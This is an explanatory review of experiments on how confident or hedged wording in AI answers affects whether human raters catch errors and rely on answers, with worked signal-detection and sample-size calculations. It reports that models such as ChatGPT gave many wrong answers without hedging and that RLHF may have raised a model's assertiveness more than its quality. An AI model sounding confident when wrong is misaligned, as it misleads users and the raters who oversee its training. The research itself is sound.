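Asking raters to choose between two answers produces data most like the preference data that developers collect. According to *Psychophysical Evaluation of Human Performance in Detecting Digital Face Image Manipulations* (2022), researchers generally assume that people who choose between two items are less affected by a readiness to say yes or no, although they may still favour one position. Randomising the order of the answers addresses this position bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their judges to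 justify each choice and let them declare a tie, so that those who saw no difference did not have to guess.

If raters consistently prefer one of two versions that make the same claims, wording matters, but they may simply enjoy reading that version more. Asking which version is more accurate comes closer to measuring what they believe. To test whether wording can lead raters to choose a wrong answer over a right one, a researcher can pair a confident wrong answer with a hedged right one, then show other raters the same two answers with the wrong one hedged and the right one confident. If fewer raters choose the right answer when it is hedged, the wording led some of them to choose the wrong one.

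Reliance is the measure closest to what matters outside the survey. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) measured how often people accepted an AI partner's contributions to a shared task. When researchers hedged only the wrong contributions, acceptance of those fell from 59% to 34%. Acceptance of the right ones went from 79% to 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. This is good evidence that hedges reduce reliance on wrong answers, but the comparison can't show whether hedges would reduce reliance on right answers just as much, because none of the right ones were hedged.

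*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that any test of whether people catch AI errors must also measure whether they leave correct output alone. The weight-guessing experiment by Sah and colleagues suggested that general questions about trust are a poor substitute for either measure.

### Step 4: Separate sensitivity from the flagging threshold

Suppose raters fail to flag 40% of wrong answers when the wording is hedged and 55% when it is confident. Confident wording may have made wrong answers harder to tell from right ones, or it may have made raters less willing to flag any answer, right or wrong.

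Psychologists distinguish these explanations with signal detection theory. In this theory, every answer arouses some amount of suspicion, and the rater flags it as wrong if the suspicion passes a level called the flagging threshold. Wrong answers arouse more suspicion on average, but the amounts for right and wrong answers overlap, so raters miss some wrong answers and flag some right ones. Sensitivity is how well a rater tells wrong answers from right ones, measured as the distance between the average suspicion for each, in standard deviations.

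Both can be calculated from the hit rate, which is the share of wrong answers that raters flag, and the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −½ [z(hits) + z(false alarms)]

Here d′ ("d-prime") is the sensitivity, and a d′ of 0 means raters cannot tell wrong answers from right ones. The flagging threshold is c, and a higher c means raters flag answers less readily. The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1.

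If raters flag 60% of the wrong hedged answers and 20% of the right ones, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(20%) is −0.842. This gives a d′ of about 1.10 and a c of about 0.29. For confident answers, a hit rate of 45% can mean different things depending on the false alarms:

| Answers | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Judgments that are correct, if half the answers are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 60% | 20% | 1.10 | 0.29 | 70% |
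| Confident, fewer false alarms | 45% | 11% | 1.10 | 0.68 | 67% |
| Confident, same false alarms | 45% | 20% | 0.72 | 0.48 | 62.5% |

If false alarms drop to 11%, raters tell wrong answers from right ones as well as before, but they need more suspicion before they flag an answer. If false alarms stay at 20%, d′ falls to 0.72, so confident wording has made errors harder to spot. In this case c rises too, because it measures the threshold from the midpoint between the average suspicion that right answers arouse and the average that wrong answers arouse. When wrong answers arouse less suspicion, that midpoint moves down even if the rater's threshold stays where it was.

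The percentage of correct judgments, shown in the last column, is misleading because it falls from 70% to 67% when only the threshold has changed, which looks like a loss of ability. *A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) makes this criticism of research on lie detection, where percentage correct has long been the standard measure.

The distinction has changed how researchers interpret real results. Bad News is an online game meant to teach players to recognize misinformation. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis of all the available data on the game. In all but two cases, it had made players more suspicious of news in general without making them better at telling true from false.

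A higher threshold can reduce raters' total mistakes when most answers are correct. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, raters with the hedged rates in the table would miss 4 errors and raise 18 false alarms, for a total of 22 mistakes. If confident wording reduced false alarms to about 10, they would miss 5 or 6 errors, for a total of about 15 or 16 mistakes. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a missed error is than a false alarm.

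Studies differ in what they count as a hit. In *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?* (Hubeny, Nahon and colleagues, 2025), a hit is a true statement that people accept as true, so the threshold, c, is for accepting claims rather than flagging them. Defining a hit as a false statement that people flag as false would leave d′ unchanged but reverse the sign of c.

The formulas also fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, because z is then infinite. This often happens when each rater judges only a few answers. A common correction adds one half to the number of flags and one to the number of answers. A rater who flags all five wrong answers then has a hit rate of 5.5/6, or 92%. Individual scores remain crude even after this correction. *Investigation of relation between cyber hygiene and news veracity judgements* notes that its own survey had only two false news items, so a person's score on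 them could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

### Step 5: Choose the sample size and the analysis

The number of judgments an experiment needs depends mainly on the size of the difference it is meant to detect. For a difference between two shares p₁ and p₂, the usual formula is

judgments per condition = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. Detecting a fall in flagging from 50% to 40% requires 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 judgments per condition. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% would require about 1,560, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed.

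These figures assume that judgments are independent, as when each person gives only one. Several judgments from one person provide less information than the same number from different people, because a suspicious person tends to be suspicious throughout. If each person gives m judgments and the correlation between them is ρ, the required number of judgments is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. Five judgments per person with a correlation of 0.3 give 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so each condition needs about 850 judgments instead of 385. But 170 people can provide these, so researchers still need to recruit fewer people than if each gave one judgment.

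Showing that wording changes sensitivity takes more data than showing that it changes hits. In the worked example, about 170 independent judgments per condition (340 in total) would be enough to detect the fall in hits from 60% to 45%. Detecting the fall in d′ from 1.10 to 0.72 would take about 400 in each of four groups (hedged wrong, hedged right, confident wrong and confident right), or roughly 1,600 in total. With a smaller study, researchers may be able to show that raters miss more errors but not why.

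Some responses will be unusable, so it helps to recruit more raters than the analysis requires. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a study of labels on AI-generated images, calculated that it needed 342 people per group and aimed to recruit 470.

An experiment also needs enough different questions. With only ten, one or two unusual ones could produce the whole effect, and recruiting more raters wouldn't reduce their influence. Bharadwaj and colleagues used 100 pairs for each feature and took the majority of three judgments on each pair. A percentage based on 100 majority verdicts has a margin of error of up to about plus or minus ten points, which is small enough to detect a strong preference but not a slight one.

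Averaging over questions before the analysis hides the uncertainty that comes from differences between questions. In the first study in *Some Evidence That Truth-Tellers Are More Attractive Than Liars*, the averaged data supported the hypotheses, but an analysis of the same data that allowed for differences between the people on video did not. The averaged result was therefore premature, though later studies with more statistical power did support the hypotheses.

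The analysis that allows for such differences is a mixed-effects model. It estimates the average effect of wording while giving each rater their own level of suspicion and each question its own difficulty. When a rater or question has little data, the model pulls its estimate towards the average instead of taking an extreme score at face value. This removes the need to correct rates of 0% or 100%. Zloteanu and Vuorre show how to build signal detection theory into such a model. Adapted to wording, it looks like this:

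z(chance of a flag) = b₀ + b₁ × wrong + b₂ × confident + b₃ × wrong × confident + rater + question

"Wrong" is ½ for wrong answers and −½ for right ones, while "confident" is 1 for confident answers and 0 for hedged ones. The last two terms adjust for each rater and question. For a typical rater and question, b₁ is the sensitivity to errors in hedged answers, and b₀ is the negative of the flagging threshold for those answers. A negative b₂ means confident wording raises the threshold, and a negative b₃ means it lowers sensitivity.

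If confident wording lowers false alarms to 11% in the worked example, b₂ is about −0.38 and b₃ is about 0. If false alarms stay at 20%, b₂ is about −0.19 and b₃ is about −0.38. A single analysis of the individual judgments gives estimates of both coefficients and their uncertainty.

That uncertainty can be large. Zloteanu and Vuorre simulated data based on a real experiment in which 106 people each judged whether 40 videos showed lies. Even with 4,240 judgments, the plausible values for d′ ran from −0.35 to 0.38, so the analysis could not establish whether people could detect lies.

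The researcher must also decide whether to show each person one answer or several. Park and colleagues showed each of their 800 participants a single explanation. This prevents carry-over, where one item affects how people judge the next. For example, a plain answer may seem unusually confident after a hesitant one, and someone who has found one planted error will look for more. But this design needs a new recruit for every judgment and cannot show how individual raters differ.

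If each rater sees several answers in both wordings, their judgments of one wording can be compared with their own judgments of the other. A suspicious rater will tend to doubt hedged and confident answers alike, so this tendency largely cancels out. The factor of 2.2 no longer applies, and the experiment usually needs fewer judgments. The statistical model should allow the effect of wording to vary between raters, since some may respond to it much more than others.

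Each rater should see a question in only one wording, because seeing both would reveal the purpose of the experiment. Half of the raters can see the confident version of a question and half the hedged version, and the groups can swap for the next question. Real raters judge many answers in a row, so this design resembles their work more closely than showing each rater a single answer. To check whether earlier answers influenced later judgments, the researcher can analyse each rater's first judgment separately.

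## The study that varied assertiveness and complexity

Hosking and colleagues ran two experiments in 2023 and presented them in 2024 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. In the first, they examined which faults lower an answer's overall score. In the second, they varied how assertive or complex the answers were, then compared the errors that raters found with those that experts found.

### Which faults lower an overall score

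The models summarized news articles, wrote product descriptions from a title and specifications, and answered how-to questions such as "Can you tell me how to make sloe gin?" In the first experiment, the answers came from MPT 30B Instruct, Falcon 40B Instruct and two sizes of Command, a model from Cohere, where Blunsom and Bartolo worked. Including a human-written text for each question, there were 900 answers. Raters saw two answers to the same question at a time, and four raters judged each answer.

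One group of raters checked for ten kinds of error, while another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. Hosking and colleagues then used a regression to predict an answer's score from its error labels. They chose a Lasso regression, which shrinks all the weights and sets the least useful ones to zero. Each weight is the number of points that an error takes off the expected score:

| Error | Points lost |
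|---|---|
| Refusing a reasonable request | 0.95 |
| Wrong format or length | 0.76 |
| Irrelevance | 0.60 |
| Repetition | 0.53 |
| Factual error | 0.35 |
| Misstating information from the request | 0.21 |

The other four kinds of error were the rarest and had weights of zero. The weight for refusals was almost three times as large as the weight for factual errors. When Hosking and colleagues repeated the analysis, leaving out one kind of error each time, the weight for factual errors stayed between 0.32 and 0.40.

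That weight probably understates how much raters mind a factual error once they notice it. Refusals are easy to recognize, but raters often disagreed about factual errors. If some wrong answers aren't labelled as errors and some correct ones are, the average scores of the two groups move closer together, which shrinks the weight. The people who scored quality may also have missed errors that the checkers caught. The low weight is therefore only weak evidence that raters care little about accuracy, though it is good evidence that overall scores are a poor guide to it.

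The error-checkers also gave each answer an overall score after going through the list. Their scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error than the scores of people who had never seen the list. Hosking and colleagues call this priming, meaning that checking for errors changed what raters had in mind when they gave the overall score. Overall scores given after a checklist therefore measure something different from those given without one, and researchers should not pool the two.

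### Four hidden instructions

For the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues dropped the human-written texts and added Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF. They placed one of four instructions before each question and hid it from the raters. The instructions asked for more than a change of tone. The cautious one told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and the assertive one as if it were very knowledgeable. A fifth condition, the baseline, had no added instruction. Each condition had 300 answers, for a total of 1,500.

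Three separate groups of Prolific raters judged them. One group scored overall quality, another checked for seven kinds of error, and the third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was, from 1 to 5. The average ratings for each condition were:

| Instruction | Assertiveness | Complexity | Overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 3.58 | 2.81 | 3.75 |
| Low assertiveness | 2.83 | 2.52 | 2.95 |
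| High assertiveness | 3.73 | 2.93 | 3.84 |
| Low complexity | 3.12 | 2.15 | 3.25 |
| High complexity | 3.77 | 3.30 | 3.86 |

The models already sounded fairly assertive without instruction, so the assertive instruction raised their assertiveness rating by only 0.15, while the cautious one lowered it by 0.75. Most of the variation in assertiveness therefore comes from making answers more hesitant. The complexity instructions also changed assertiveness, and complex answers sounded slightly more assertive than those written under the assertive instruction.

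Hosking and colleagues told the error-checkers to look up facts on Wikipedia or Google and paid them £0.60 per pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time a rater had to read the question, which in the summary task included a news article, then read two answers and check each for seven kinds of error. Few raters could have had time to look up more than one or two facts.

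The three researchers served as the experts and labelled 300 of the answers. Hosking (2024), in *Navigating biases in human feedback for AI training*, explains that they took the time to check each answer carefully because they "had a vested interest in the study".

### How many errors the raters missed

After setting aside refusals, Hosking and colleagues reported the share of answers with a factual error according to each group. The last column, which is not in their paper, follows from the other two:

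| Instruction | Raters found | Experts found | Least share of errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 4.3% | 20.3% | 79% |
| Low assertiveness | 7.1% | 12.5% | 43% |
| High assertiveness | 2.2% | 24.6% | 91% |
| Low complexity | 5.1% | 25.0% | 80% |
| High complexity | 4.4% | 18.6% | 76% |

At the experts' baseline rate, 1,000 answers would include 203 wrong ones. The raters would flag 43 answers. Even if all 43 were wrong, the raters would have missed the other 160, or 79% of the errors. In general:

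least share missed = 1 − (raters' rate / experts' rate)

This calculation assumes that the experts' labels are correct, that the answers they labelled are typical of their condition, and that raters raised no false alarms. If either of the first two assumptions is wrong, the true figure could be higher or lower. If raters did raise false alarms, it could only be higher, because fewer of their flags would then have marked real errors.

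Hosking and colleagues compared the groups by subtraction instead. The experts' rate was 5.4 points above the raters' for cautious answers and 22.3 points above it for assertive ones. This gap grows when there are more errors to find, even if raters are equally good at finding them. If raters always caught a fifth of the errors, the gaps at the experts' two rates would be 10 and 20 points. The actual gaps differ by more, so the larger number of errors in assertive answers explains only part of the difference between them.

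The same pattern appears for answers that misstate information from the request, such as a summary that changes a figure in the article. Raters missed at least 42% of these errors in cautious answers, 67% at baseline and 87% in assertive answers. This supports the pattern but doesn't independently confirm it, since the same raters judged the same answers.

### How much could be chance

The experts' figures rest on few answers. Spread evenly, 300 answers over five conditions is 60 each, and the percentages fit samples of 48 to 60 once the refusals are gone. These counts give 95% intervals, the ranges of values that are reasonably compatible with the data:

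| Instruction | Errors experts found | Interval for experts' rate | Interval for least share missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 12 of 59 | 12–32% | 56–90% |
| Low assertiveness | 6 of 48 | 6–25% | 0–77% |
| High assertiveness | 14 of 57 | 15–37% | 78–96% |
| Low complexity | 15 of 60 | 16–37% | 61–89% |
| High complexity | 11 of 59 | 11–30% | 50–89% |

The intervals for the experts' rates are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples. The intervals in the last column also account for random variation in the raters' figures, which are based on about 290 answers per condition, or about 228 for the cautious instruction.

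The experts found about twice as many errors in assertive answers as in cautious ones (14 against 6), but the difference could easily be chance. The difference in how often raters flagged errors is less likely to be chance. They flagged about 16 of the 228 cautious answers and about 6 of some 290 assertive ones, a difference of 4.9 percentage points with an interval from about 1 to 9. Neither condition differs reliably from the baseline in how often raters flagged errors, so the evidence for an effect of assertiveness comes from comparing assertive answers with cautious ones.

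Differences in accuracy can't plausibly explain why raters flagged fewer assertive answers than cautious ones. For accuracy to explain the gap, assertive answers would need to have less than a third as many errors as cautious ones, but by the experts' counts they had between 0.8 and 4.7 times as many.

### False alarms and the experts' own expectations

The table gives the minimum share of errors that raters could have missed in each condition, not the actual share. Raters missed at least 43% of the errors in cautious answers and at least 91% in assertive answers, but the actual share could have been 91% in both. In that case, correct flags would cover only 1.1% of cautious answers, and the other 6 points of the 7.1% that raters flagged would be false alarms. Since 87.5% of cautious answers were correct, raters would have produced that many false alarms by flagging just under 7% of the correct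 ones.

That rate is believable. In the first experiment, raters said that 8.3% of the human-written texts contained a factual error, compared with 4.2% to 6.9% for the four models. Professionals had written the summaries among those texts, so some of the flags were probably mistaken. Hesitant wording could easily prompt more mistaken flags. The raters' figures may therefore reflect a change in how readily they flagged errors, without any change in how well they detected them.

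The researchers who labelled the answers also knew what they expected to find and could easily recognize an assertive answer. If they searched assertive answers harder, they would have found more errors in them. If the combined error rate, 20 of 105 (19%), is applied to both conditions instead, raters would have missed at least 63% of errors in cautious answers and 88% in assertive ones. This gap is smaller than the one calculated from separate error rates, but it does not depend entirely on the researchers having found more errors in assertive answers.

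### Different answers as well as different wording

The instructions often changed the content of the models' answers, not just the style. Asked how to make sloe gin, the larger Command model normally gave a recipe with sloes, sugar, cinnamon, cloves and nutmeg. Under the assertive instruction, it gave a different recipe, with sugar and water but no spices. Under the cautious instruction, it gave a disclaimer that it didn't know much about sloe gin, followed by instructions for making regular gin. If a rater finds an error in one of these answers, the error may be in a claim that the others don't contain.

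The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues excluded refusals from their main results. If models tended to refuse questions they would have got wrong, the questions left in the cautious condition were easier than those in the other conditions. With refusals included, the gap between experts and raters is 5.0 points for cautious answers, 15.5 at baseline and 20.8 for assertive answers, almost the same as without them. But including refusals doesn't show what the models would have written if they had answered.

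Hosking and colleagues noticed that the remaining cautious answers tended to be shorter and to make fewer factual claims. That may be why the experts found fewer errors in them. It could also explain why raters seemed to catch a larger share of the errors, since a person can check much more of a short answer than of a long one in three minutes. The experiment cannot separate this explanation from the effect of tone.

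Hosking and colleagues also sorted all the answers by how assertive they sounded, regardless of which instruction had produced them. Raters found fewer errors in the more assertive ones. This shows that the relationship doesn't depend on the instructions alone, but differences in length, subject and accuracy could still explain it.

### What a majority of four raters hides

Hosking and colleagues combined the four raters' labels by majority and counted a tie as half an error. If only one rater noticed a mistake, the combined label recorded none. Suppose each rater independently catches a share p of the errors. The combined label catches an error in full when three or four raters notice it and by half when exactly two do. Adding these up gives

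share caught by the combined label = 3p² − 2p³

If each of four raters catches 30% of errors, the chance that three or four notice a given error is 8.4%, and the chance that exactly two do is 26.5%. Adding half of that 26.5% to the 8.4% means the combined label catches about 22% of errors.

Majority labels can also exaggerate differences between conditions. If each rater catches 30% of errors in cautious answers and 20% in assertive ones, the majority will catch about 22% and 10%. This makes the catch rate for cautious answers about twice the rate for assertive ones, when for a single rater it is 1.5 times. If we apply the formula in reverse to the study's figures, still assuming no false alarms, a single rater would have missed about 45% of errors in cautious answers and 82% in assertive ones, compared with 43% and 91% for the majority labels.

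The agreement figures from the first experiment suggest that majority labels removed many flags. Hosking and colleagues had five extra raters judge 200 of the pairs and measured agreement with Gwet's AC1:

AC1 = (A − C) / (1 − C), where C = 2f(1 − f)

A is how often two raters agree, C is the agreement expected by chance, and f is the share of answers that a single rater flags. AC1 was 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, which Hosking and colleagues call good agreement. But AC1 can be high when raters flag few answers, even if they flag different ones. Two raters who each flagged 16% of answers at random would agree about 74% of the time and reach an AC1 of 0.64.

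If the raters agreed at least as often as they would by chance, each must have flagged at least about 16% of answers as factually wrong. After their labels were combined, only 6% of answers had a factual-error label. Random flagging at a 16% rate would have left about 7%, so the raters may have agreed very little about which answers were wrong. Each may have noticed different errors, or many of the flags may have been false alarms. In either case, the way the labels were combined could explain much of the gap between the raters' 4.3% and the experts' 20.3% in the second experiment.

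Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo publicly released the individual raters' labels in *human-feedback-paper*, along with the combined labels, the analysis code and the settings for the expert labelling. Matching each rater's label to the expert's label for the same answer would give the missed-error rate and the false-alarm rate directly. It would also show whether the contrast holds for individual raters. Majority labels can differ between conditions even when individual raters flag equally often, if the raters agree with each other more in one condition.

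Even allowing for these objections, raters' combined labels marked fewer assertive answers than cautious ones as factually wrong, although the assertive answers were not much more accurate and may have been less so. Such labels are therefore unreliable for comparing the accuracy of models that differ in tone. It remains uncertain how many more errors a rater misses because of assertive wording itself.

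### Little evidence either way on complexity

The experiment is too small to support Hosking's conclusion that complexity doesn't seem to bias raters. Raters found factual errors in 5.1% of simple answers and 4.4% of complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Relative to the number of errors that experts found, raters flagged complex answers 1.2 times as often as simple ones, but the interval runs from about 0.4 to 3.2. Complex wording could have more than halved the rate at which raters flagged errors, or tripled it, without this experiment detecting the change.

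Hosking and colleagues also infer from the expert labels that complex answers contain fewer factual errors. The experts found 11 errors in 59 complex answers and 15 in 60 simple ones, a difference of 6.4 percentage points. Chance could easily have produced this difference, since the confidence interval runs from 8 points more errors in complex answers to 21 points fewer.

The result is even harder to interpret because complex answers sounded much more assertive than simple ones, at 3.77 against 3.12. If sounding assertive makes raters miss errors, they should have missed more in the complex answers, yet the lowest shares missed were 76% and 80%. Difficult language may have made some raters suspicious and offset the effect of assertiveness, or the samples may have been too small to show a difference.

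Repetition was the only fault that raters clearly seemed to overlook in complex answers. Experts found it in 15.2% of complex answers and raters in 3.2%, compared with 5.1% and 3.2% of baseline answers. People may read difficult text less closely and so miss the repetition. However, the experts' 15.2% represents only nine answers, and overlooking repetition is different from accepting a false claim.

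### Why assertive answers scored higher

Across the answers, overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Hosking and colleagues point out that it is unclear which causes which, since people may prefer assertive answers or may perceive good answers as assertive.

The wording of the survey probably raised the first correlation. The question, headed "Persuasiveness", asked how assertive and persuasive the answer was, and raters are likely to think a convincing answer is good, whatever its tone. The cautious instruction may have strengthened the correlation further by producing unhelpful answers that scored low on both scales.

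To look for signs that RLHF makes models more assertive, Hosking and colleagues compared Llama 2 with the larger Command model. At the same level of quality, Llama 2's answers sounded more assertive. Llama 2 also changed its style more when told to, and its quality usually fell more as a result. They suggest that RLHF may have increased Llama 2's assertiveness more than its quality, but call the evidence preliminary.

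Command is an awkward comparison because it also learned from human preferences. Cohere fine-tuned it on preference scores without RLHF, so the study compares two ways of using preferences. The models also came from different companies and differed in size, at 52 billion and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Because the study used one model of each kind, any of these differences could explain the result. A better test would train copies of a single base model in different ways.

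No one appears to have published a direct replication of either experiment on models from 2025 or 2026. In the closest later test, an experiment with hedges and boosters, Park and colleagues also found that people noticed fewer errors when the tone was confident.

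## How confident and hedged wording changes judgments of wrong answers

After Hosking and colleagues found that raters flagged fewer errors in assertive answers, other researchers tested tone in more controlled ways. Some asked people to find errors, some asked whether they would use an answer without checking it, and others asked which of two answers they preferred. People can rely on a confident answer without judging its accuracy, and they can prefer an answer they know is false, so only the error-finding tests can show that confident wording makes errors harder to notice.

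### Finding errors in an explanation

The later experiment by Park and colleagues comes closest to measuring missed errors. Each of its 800 participants judged one explanation of a moral verdict about a picture. About a quarter of the explanations were sound, and the rest had a missing step, a contradiction or an invented detail. Participants said whether the reasoning contained a factual or logical error, then rated their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the system from 1 to 7:

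| Tone | Flagged an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Confident explanations were flagged 9.9 percentage points less often than hedged ones, with an interval from about 1 to 19. The gap between confident and neutral explanations was 6.5 points. Based on the percentages alone, this gap could be due to chance, but it was significant at the 5% level in a regression that accounted for error type and scenario difficulty. Neutral explanations were not plain statements, since they could include words such as "likely" and "suggests".

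These percentages probably include flags on sound explanations as well as flawed ones. They average 46%, which is much closer to the 48% of all explanations that participants flagged than to the 58% of flawed explanations they flagged. The widths of the confidence intervals also imply about 740 responses, but there were only about 600 flawed explanations. Confident wording could therefore have reduced either correct flags or false alarms.

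If a quarter of the explanations in each tone were sound, two quite different accounts fit the totals:

| Account | Hits, hedged | Hits, confident | False alarms, hedged | False alarms, confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flagging threshold rose | 61% | 50% | 18% | 11% |
| Errors became harder to spot | 62% | 49% | 15.5% | 15.5% |

The hit rates are almost the same under both accounts, so only the false alarms could distinguish them. Each tone had only about 67 sound explanations. If the threshold alone changed, participants would have flagged about 12 of the hedged ones and 7 of the confident ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Detecting it reliably would take nearly 500 sound explanations in each tone, about seven times as many. The experiment is good evidence that confident wording makes people flag fewer explanations, but it can't show whether they also become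 worse at telling flawed reasoning from sound reasoning.

Participants' readiness to report errors when they disagreed with a verdict mattered more than the tone. They flagged 82% of contradictions when the verdict did not match the reference label and 55% when it did. The rates were 78% and 51% for invented details, and 48% and 31% for missing steps.

Park and colleagues stress that confident wording led people to flag fewer errors but left agreement and trust largely unchanged. However, the experiment was unlikely to detect the small increases in trust and agreement that would be expected from the additional missed errors. Among people who saw a flawed explanation, those who missed the error rated their trust 1.1 points higher and their agreement 0.8 points higher than those who flagged it. If confident wording leads one more person in ten to miss an error, average trust should rise by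 only about 0.11 and average agreement by 0.08. Between hedged and confident explanations, they rose by 0.14 and 0.08. Both increases are well within the margin of error, so the result is compatible with trust rising as much as the missed errors would predict.

The subject also limits how well the experiment's results apply to factual answers. Nobody can look up whether a moral verdict is right, and participants may have thought some of the missing steps were too obvious to state. But everything they needed to check the explanation was on one page, and the median participant spent 6.8 minutes on the task. Confident wording might have a larger effect on claims that take a separate search to check, such as how many time zones France has.

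### Deciding whether to use an answer

In reliance experiments, people say what they would do with an answer. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, had 25 people answer trivia questions about the capitals of little-known countries with help from an AI agent called Marvin. Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's", and not the answer itself, so they had only the wording to go on when they chose whether to use the answer or look it up later.

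Participants relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time when the reply opened with a booster and about 10% of the time when it opened with a hedge. This gap is far larger than the ten points in the experiment by Park and colleagues, as expected when people have no other information. The result shows that people understand hedges as warnings and will act on them, but not that boosters hide errors, since there were no errors to find.

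In other versions of the game, new groups of 25 saw Marvin's complete answers for 50 rounds and got feedback after each. A player who relied on a right answer gained a point, one who relied on a wrong answer lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing. If p is the chance that Marvin is right, then

expected score from relying = p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−1) = 2p − 1

Relying on an answer earns points on average whenever p, the probability that it is right, is above one half. For one group, Marvin gave five wrong answers confidently during the first 20 rounds, so only 66% of its confident answers in those rounds were right. Players relied on 81% of the confident answers, including 73% of the wrong ones. Zhou and colleagues call this overreliance, but relying on a confident answer still earned 0.32 points on average, so a player who knew nothing about capitals would have done best to rely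 on all of them. The players had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since to reach 81% overall they must have relied on about 85% of the confident answers that were right.

Outside the game, errors often cost more than correct answers earn. If a right answer is worth G and a wrong one costs L, relying pays only when

p > L / (G + L)

If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, relying on an answer is worthwhile only when its chance of being right is above 80%, so relying on answers that are right 66% of the time is a bad policy. Whether people rely too much on confident wording therefore depends on the stakes and on how often confident answers are right, as well as on how people react to tone.

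Marvin's early mistakes had a lasting effect. In the remaining 30 rounds, Marvin used boosters only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. Players who had first met the overconfident Marvin made the right decision in 86% of these rounds, compared with 98% for players whose Marvin had hedged five right answers early on. Zhou and colleagues excluded the worst-performing fifth of players as likely spammers, so ordinary users would probably do worse than these figures suggest.

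### Why plain statements draw so much reliance

Players relied on plain openings such as "The answer is" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on boosters, which are phrases that express strong confidence. In a later experiment, described in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) found that bilingual participants relied on plain statements even more than on boosters.

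Conversation between people suggests a reason. Cooperative speakers acknowledge when they are unsure, according to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on how people and models express doubt. Listeners can therefore take an unhedged statement as a sign that the speaker has no doubts. A booster adds little, and it may make listeners wonder why the speaker needed it. "Russia definitely has the most time zones" sounds like a reply to someone who has disagreed. Speakers also use boosters to persuade, which gives listeners a reason to be cautious.

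The openings also differed in that "I'm certain it's" describes the speaker's state of mind, while "The answer is" sounds more like a textbook answer key. These explanations are plausible, but neither reliance experiment tested them.

A plain statement is therefore closer in effect to a boosted one than to a hedged one. An experiment that compares only hedged and boosted answers may find a large difference that comes almost entirely from the hedges, and deleting every "definitely" from a set of answers might change people's reliance very little. Most of the risk may come from answers with neither hedges nor boosters. Ulmer and colleagues cite a March 2025 Columbia Journalism Review test in which ChatGPT gave wrong answers to 67% of questions about the source of news extracts but hedged only 7.5% of its responses.

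### The same phrase in another language or from another speaker

Rathi and colleagues studied models' wording in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. They left Mandarin out of the reliance experiment because the models produced too few hedges in it. For each of the other languages, 45 people who also spoke English judged 30 replies in that language and 30 in English, again from the opening words alone. Rathi and colleagues then combined people's reliance on boosters with the error rate of GPT-4o when it used them:

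| Language | Reliance on boosters | Boosted answers that were wrong | Estimated share both wrong and relied on |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

The last column is the product of the other two, so it estimates harm rather than measuring it. It assumes that people rely on confident answers equally often whether the answers are right or wrong. This must be true when people see only the opening words, but players who saw Marvin's complete answers relied somewhat less on the wrong ones. The two rates also come from different questions. People judged replies about capital cities, while the model made its errors on multiple-choice questions in many academic subjects.

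The comparison between languages is firmer because the same people judged both. They relied more on Japanese replies than on English ones for every type of marker, including hedges. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, and so did GPT-4o, which used weak expressions in 59% of the Japanese replies that contained a marker. If speakers hedge right and wrong answers alike, a hedge is weak evidence that an answer is wrong, so listeners have good reason to discount it. A model that hedges more in Japanese may therefore not make its users more careful.

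How certain a phrase sounds to people can also differ from how willing they are to act on it. Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, asked native speakers of seven languages how likely an AI model seemed to think its answer was correct. Japanese speakers gave confident phrases lower values than speakers of the other six languages. Yet in the experiment by Rathi and colleagues, people relied on boosters most in Japanese. The two studies used different phrases, and Terranova and colleagues had only nine usable Japanese participants, so the results may not actually conflict. But listeners could also hear less certainty in a phrase and still consider it enough to act on.

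A phrase's effect also depends on the speaker's other statements. In *Rel-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) presented 50 people with two agents that used the same number of moderately confident phrases, such as "I believe it's". One agent mixed them with boosters and the other with hedges. People relied on the moderate phrases less when they came from the agent that usually sounded certain, presumably because "I believe" sounded like doubt by comparison. A rater comparing two answers side by side may likewise read a mild hedge as a serious one if the other answer has no hedges.

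Reliance rose by an average of 1.7% when an agent sometimes opened with a greeting such as "I'm happy to help!", even though the greeting contained no information about the answer.

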